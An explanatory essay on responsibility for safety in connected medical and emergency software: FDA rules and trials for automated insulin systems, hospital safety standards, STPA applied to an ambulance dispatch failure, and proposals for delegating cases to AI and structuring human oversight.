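In an automated insulin system, a sensor measures glucose under the skin, a controller (a dosing program) calculates how much insulin the wearer needs, and a pump delivers it. In a hybrid system the wearer still enters meals, but nobody approves the adjustments the controller makes day and night. The controller therefore has a lot of effective authority, and a serious mistake could kill the wearer.

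The FDA created a separate class for each part: the sensor in March 2018, the pump in February 2019 and the controller in December 2019. Manufacturers can therefore pair their devices with compatible ones from other companies, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. The rules are in FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) for sensors, FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) for pumps, and FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) for controllers.

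| Device | What it must do for the other devices | What must happen if data or a connection is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Give readings that meet numerical limits on error | Gaps must not be long enough to stop the other devices from doing their job |
| Controller | Use only sensors and pumps from the approved classes, unless the FDA accepts an alternative | Treatment stays safe, and the controller logs what happened |
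| Pump | Deliver doses accurately, detect blockages and confirm commands | Treatment stays safe, for example because the pump returns to a preset rate |

In the study that a sensor's manufacturer submits, more than 87 per cent of readings must be within 20 per cent of a laboratory measurement, with a margin for chance. The sensor must also never show more than 180 milligrams per decilitre when the true value is below 70, since the controller might then order insulin for someone who already has too much. A controller's manufacturer can therefore know how wrong a reading is likely to be, even if it has never worked with the sensor's manufacturer.

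The FDA also requires the controller's manufacturer to have a detailed plan for how the companies involved will divide the handling of complaints, reports of harm and investigations. The devices must keep a log of commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. If a woman wakes with very high glucose, the log might show that the controller ordered insulin at 2.10 a.m. and the pump reported a blockage at 2.15. Without the log, each company could truthfully say it had found no fault in its own records, as Telstra did when emergency calls failed to reach it.

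This is not quite full ownership, because the plan can divide the work in several ways and the FDA's rules don't settle who compensates a patient. The connections can also fail. When it authorised the first controller, the FDA warned that lost communication or a cyberattack could lead to incorrect doses, according to Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller*. But unlike the daughter, the wearer has somewhere to take a complaint.

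### What the insulin trials found

Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested Control-IQ, the system with the first controller in the new class, in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. They assigned twice as many patients to Control-IQ as to the comparison group, which used a pump and a sensor without automated dosing. The main difference between the groups was therefore whether a program connected the two devices. The patients came from seven US university centres (ACP, *Closed-loop system offers better control than pump with sensor, six-month trial finds*, 2019).

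The main outcome was the share of time that a patient's glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. The review *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that, among 168 patients, this share rose from 61 to 71 per cent with Control-IQ, an increase of 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59 per cent in the comparison group.

A glucose sensor both guided the treatment and measured its success, so a sensor error could make the treatment look better than it was. But patients' HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past few months, also improved.

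Later studies agree with this result. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combined seven randomised trials and found a gain of 11.75 points (95 per cent confidence interval 9.54 to 13.97). In *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, more than 9,000 people kept a gain of over 10 points for a year. That analysis used the manufacturer's database and included only people who had used the system for 12 consecutive months, so it can't show how many people stopped using it earlier. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, combined ten trials of automated systems in adults with type 2 diabetes and found a gain of 22 points.

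The evidence on rare harms is less reassuring. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* found eight cases of ketoacidosis among 519 young people in six trials, seven of them in the automated groups. It estimates the rate was 2.24 times as high with automation (confidence interval 1.13 to 4.42). This interval looks too narrow for eight cases. Even with four cases in each group, a standard calculation would put the upper limit at about 16 times the lower one, whereas the reported upper limit is only about four times the lower one. The increase is too large to ignore, although it might be due to chance.

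Another review, *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, reports that researchers attributed the ketoacidosis in its trials to people not using the device properly or to failures of the infusion set, which carries insulin from the pump into the body. They attributed none to the algorithm. Engineers therefore know what to repair, but a child with a blocked tube gets no insulin however good the algorithm is, so the FDA was right to include blockage detection in the rules for pumps.

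### Why insulin is an easier case

Automated insulin delivery has one main goal, and a sensor measures progress towards it every few minutes. If a dose is too small, the patient's glucose stays high and the controller can order more. There was no such feedback in the father's case, where the first sign that priority 3 was wrong might have come when a crew reached him 24 minutes later.

The system also needs only two connections, one from the sensor to the controller and one from the controller to the pump, whereas a hospital with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs. The same patient uses the system every day and can learn how it behaves. With some systems, the wearer can also turn the automation off. A clearance letter from the FDA (2025) describes a manual mode on the Omnipod 5, another automated system, in which the wearer keeps using the pump but disables the algorithm.

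The biggest difference is probably that an ambulance service has to choose between patients when it reserves a vehicle for the most urgent calls, while an insulin controller never has to make such a choice. The service can't work out how to choose by using better sensors.

The technology may also work well for reasons that have little to do with the FDA's division of responsibility. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* followed children and adolescents in British Columbia who used either a commercial system or an open-source one that a local diabetes centre had built and supported. The two groups had similar glucose control, which suggests that the dosing doesn't depend on the commercial arrangements. But the families with open-source systems still had a centre to contact, and average glucose levels can't show how well anyone would have investigated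 a rare fault.

Formal review also delays updates. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) shows that the agency cleared an updated Control-IQ 68 days after receiving the application. The Omnipod 5 application took 176 days. If an update would prevent harm, patients remain at risk while they wait for it. An ambulance service that needed several months to approve every repair would have the same problem, so the owner of its connected system should be able to turn off a dangerous connection at once and leave the full review for the replacement.

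### The responsible organisation and the safety officer

Hospitals have had a standard for this kind of ownership since 2010, IEC 80001-1, which covers the risks of connecting medical devices to a hospital's network. Its first edition made the "responsible organisation", usually the hospital, accountable for the whole network. Senior managers had to appoint a risk manager and agree on each party's responsibilities with the device makers and IT suppliers. The 2021 edition also covers health software, and organisations that follow it are expected to manage the risks before, during and after connection.

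Making the hospital responsible for its network, as the standard does, is a good way to deal with suppliers who each vouch for only their own product. But the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, and a hospital can be responsible for a network without any particular employee knowing what is on it.

England's DCB0160 standard comes closer to naming a person. It requires health organisations that introduce an IT system to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with suitable training. The officer oversees a log of hazards and a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. A companion standard, DCB0129, puts similar duties on manufacturers.

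Having an officer is weak evidence that a hospital complies in any useful sense. An inspector could learn more by asking for the hazard log entry for one particular connection, such as a transcript that feeds an urgency score. A hospital might have an approved safety case for each tool but no such entry, because it introduced the tools years apart. The chain may also cross into organisations that the standard doesn't cover. In the UK, for example, a phone company answers emergency calls before transferring them to the ambulance service.

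A named officer may also have too little power. Suppose the officer warns that 15 seconds is too short for a dispatcher to check a proposal, but the operations director refuses to lengthen the timer because that would slow dispatch. If the officer can only record the risk, she could be blamed instead of the dispatcher because her name is on the safety case. Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. To avoid this, the service could let her stop a connection from going live and require anyone who overrules her to sign for the decision, which would make the director the named decision-maker for the timer.

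### Looking for unsafe instructions

An owner has to find dangerous connections before they hurt someone. Testing each component for faults won't find every dangerous connection, since none of the tools in the father's case malfunctioned. The owner can also use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson, to look for instructions that could be unsafe even when every component works.

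The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. For an ambulance service, one loss is that a patient dies or suffers lasting harm because the right help comes late. Another is that someone else suffers the same harm because an ambulance went to a call that didn't need it. Next, they draw a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back. They then consider four ways each instruction could be unsafe: it is missing when someone needs it, it causes danger when given, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or ends too soon. Finally, they work out how each of these could happen and write constraints to prevent it.

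| Unsafe instruction in the father's case | Missing feedback | Possible constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing: nobody calls the heart team | The hospital doesn't know that the call handler heard him breathing hard | The call handler can add a note that reaches the hospital |
| Causes danger: a rule removes the nearest ambulance from the list | The dispatcher doesn't know that a closer ambulance is free | The screen shows reserved ambulances, and the dispatcher can release one |
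| Wrong time: the order goes out after 15 seconds, when a check takes 40 | The software has no record that the dispatcher is still checking | The timer stops when the dispatcher opens the call notes |
| Lasts too long: priority 3 stands while he gets worse | Nobody asks the daughter how he is doing | Another call about the same patient reopens the priority |

This analysis helps an owner by turning a vague complaint about "integration" into four repairs. One supplier can't do them all, because the first needs the hospital's cooperation, the second needs a manager to change the rule about reserved ambulances, and the last two need changes to the call centre's software.

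Some of the constraints could harm other patients. If dispatchers release reserved ambulances too freely, none may be left for the next cardiac arrest. Stopping the timer also delays help. In a service with 300 calls a day, a 40-second check on every call would add 200 minutes of waiting a day. If dispatchers opened the notes only on the 5 per cent of calls that worried them, the total would be 10 minutes. The second arrangement is much better, provided dispatchers have some reason to worry about the right calls, such as a note that the patient is struggling to breathe.

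STPA doesn't estimate how likely each problem is, so the service can't use it to work out which repair would save the most lives. The result also depends on who takes part. A team without a call handler might never learn that callers' breathing is audible.

### Letting software decide defined cases

Some unsafe instructions are less likely if software acts alone only on cases it handles well. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI tool decide the cases that meet defined delegation criteria and only support the clinician in the rest. They hope this will produce better results than existing ways of combining people with AI, and perhaps save clinicians time.

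Suppose a clinician has 50 hours to review 1,000 scans, or three minutes for each. If software decides the 600 simplest, she has seven and a half minutes for each of the other 400. This could easily be safer than having her look quickly at all 1,000, and it is more honest than asking her to sign 600 results she has no time to check.

If the software decides 600 scans and is wrong about one in 200, three patients get a wrong result that no clinician has seen. A random check of 60 of those scans would have only about a 27 per cent chance of including at least one of the three. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, warns that excessive delegation can stay invisible until it has consequences, and that the safe limit depends on the tool, the risk and the reviewers available. In a connected system, the limit can also change when someone updates a different tool. For instance, if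 a new transcription model starts leaving out hesitations, more calls may look simple enough for the software to decide.

Delegation criteria therefore need an owner who keeps checking them. New Orleans already uses something like this approach for crash calls, but there are no published data on how often it goes wrong. Jia and colleagues argue for delegation in general, but their argument is not trial evidence that it helps patients.

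### Four kinds of oversight

Delegation divides cases between people and software. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, instead match the kind of oversight to the task, in systems such as power grids and transport. They describe four modes:

- **Out of the loop:** software acts within fixed safety limits and without routine human involvement. This suits tasks that people are too slow to do, such as balancing a power grid in milliseconds.
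- **On the loop:** software acts while a person watches and can take over.
- **In the loop:** software can't act until a person approves. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend this when a mistake could cause major harm.
- **In command:** people set the goals and limits, and decide when software must hand over control. This is for crises and hard choices between goals.

A service can use different modes for different tasks. For an emergency call, software could locate the phone with people out of the loop and propose an ambulance with a person on the loop, while managers decide in public which patients get the reserved vehicles. Choosing a mode for each task helps avoid arguments about whether the whole system is "autonomous".

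The labels can also mislead. The dispatcher in the father's case is formally on the loop because she can change the order before it goes out. But the check takes 40 seconds and she has only 15, so in practice she is usually out of the loop. An owner should therefore measure how long a real intervention takes before assigning the mode.

Sharma and Pursiainen develop the modes from regulations, standards and earlier research. They don't report testing whether organisations that use the modes have fewer failures.

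### Teams and their questions

Most of these proposals involve one person supervising one system. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, point out that teams usually carry out clinical oversight. They apply a framework from the political economist Elinor Ostrom for studying an institution's written and unwritten rules, such as who may join a team, who knows what, and how the team reaches a decision.

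In the English and Welsh health service, each patient admitted to hospital has a named responsible consultant, but other professionals keep some responsibility for their own part of the work. This is a promising model for connected tools because the patient has one person to ask, and nobody has to pretend that the consultant did all the work.

The consultant also oversees junior doctors partly by asking questions. If a junior doctor recommends sending a patient home, the consultant can ask what else he considered and how sure he is. She may learn as much from his hesitation as from his answer. She can't question an urgency score of 3 in this way, so the team needs someone who understands how the software produced it. Morgan and colleagues cite a report that found the health service had few digital specialists in senior positions and often paid them on administrative scales. A specialist employed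 on those terms might find it hard to tell a consultant that a popular tool is unsafe.

A team is probably most useful for reviewing the chain before and after incidents, while one person on each shift has the authority to act, because a team can't meet during a 15-second timer. A team can also struggle to spot mistakes if automation has taken away the routine work from which junior staff would have learned to do so. Morgan and colleagues present their analysis as a direction for research and say that it needs empirical work.

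### A central platform for hospital software

A hospital could also enforce its rules through software. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* proposes a central platform through which all of a hospital's AI agents would have to work. Before an agent could read a record or run a model, the platform would check the user's role, the purpose and the country's rules. It would also record each event in a log that nobody could alter.

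A log like this would have let the daughter see the transcript, the score and the time of each step in one place afterwards, instead of asking several organisations for them. But the platform might not have helped her father on the day. Each of the five tools had permission to do its job, so a system that checked only permissions would have approved every step. To prevent the delay, someone would have had to add a rule about the combination of tools, such as one of the constraints from STPA.

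The developers, all three of them executives of a technology company, built a prototype, which goes further than the proposals on teams and modes. They tested it on 5,000 synthetic patient records, with one agent to estimate patients' risk, another to find bottlenecks and a third to keep the log. They generated the "high-risk" labels from a formula, so the risk model had to learn their assumptions about illness. The prototype can show that the parts exchange data and record what they do, but not that the platform would make real patients safer or save staff time.

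A central platform also creates a single point of failure. Suppose a hospital has five separate tools, each out of action for 0.1 per cent of the year, or nearly nine hours. If they fail independently, there will be about 44 hours a year when at least one is down, but almost none when all five are. If they all depend on a platform with the same reliability, the hospital loses all five at once for nearly nine hours a year. A mistaken access rule on the platform could similarly block every doctor who needs a certain kind of record.

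A hospital could adapt a partial solution from the insulin pump, which can go back to a safe preset rate when it loses contact with the controller. The hospital would decide in advance what each tool should do without the platform. For example, a laboratory system might keep sending results directly to the ward, while software that orders drugs might stop and alert the doctor that it has stopped.

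### What an owner needs at a minimum

The owner first needs a map of the system's connections in order to manage them. For each connection, the map should record what passes across it, what happens if nobody acts, what happens if it fails, and who can change it. The map has to include fixed rules and contracts as well as AI. In Seattle, a map of the software alone would have left out the contract change that exempted some ambulances from time standards. The map also has to stay current, so suppliers must tell the owner before an update changes what their tool sends or receives.

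The owner also needs the authority to disconnect a tool without the agreement of its supplier or the department that likes it. Australia's Triple Zero custodian lacks this direct control and has to go through a regulator to compel a phone company to act. Connections can fail at any hour, so someone on every shift must be able to use the authority. That person also needs a safe way to keep working after the tool is disconnected. A service that plans to fall back on paper, as London's did in 1992, has to practise it.

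When a case passes from one organisation to another, each may be unwilling to let the other switch off its software. They can still agree that the sender remains responsible until the receiver confirms that it has the case. Insulin controllers and pumps already exchange such confirmations. An ambulance service and a hospital could do the same, with a person following up any alert not confirmed within a set time.

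Finally, the owner needs error data from every handoff. The simplest check is to compare what one tool sends with what the next receives. If doctors order 1,000 appointments and clinics receive 970, someone should look for the other 30 that day. This check could have exposed the veterans' lost orders almost immediately. The owner should also know how often people correct each tool and how many errors planted as tests they stop.

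The most valuable data may come from the end of the chain, which in the father's case is the hospital's diagnosis. If hospitals send diagnoses back to the ambulance service, the owner can look for other calls in which "indigestion" turned out to be a heart attack and change how the software scores similar calls in the future.
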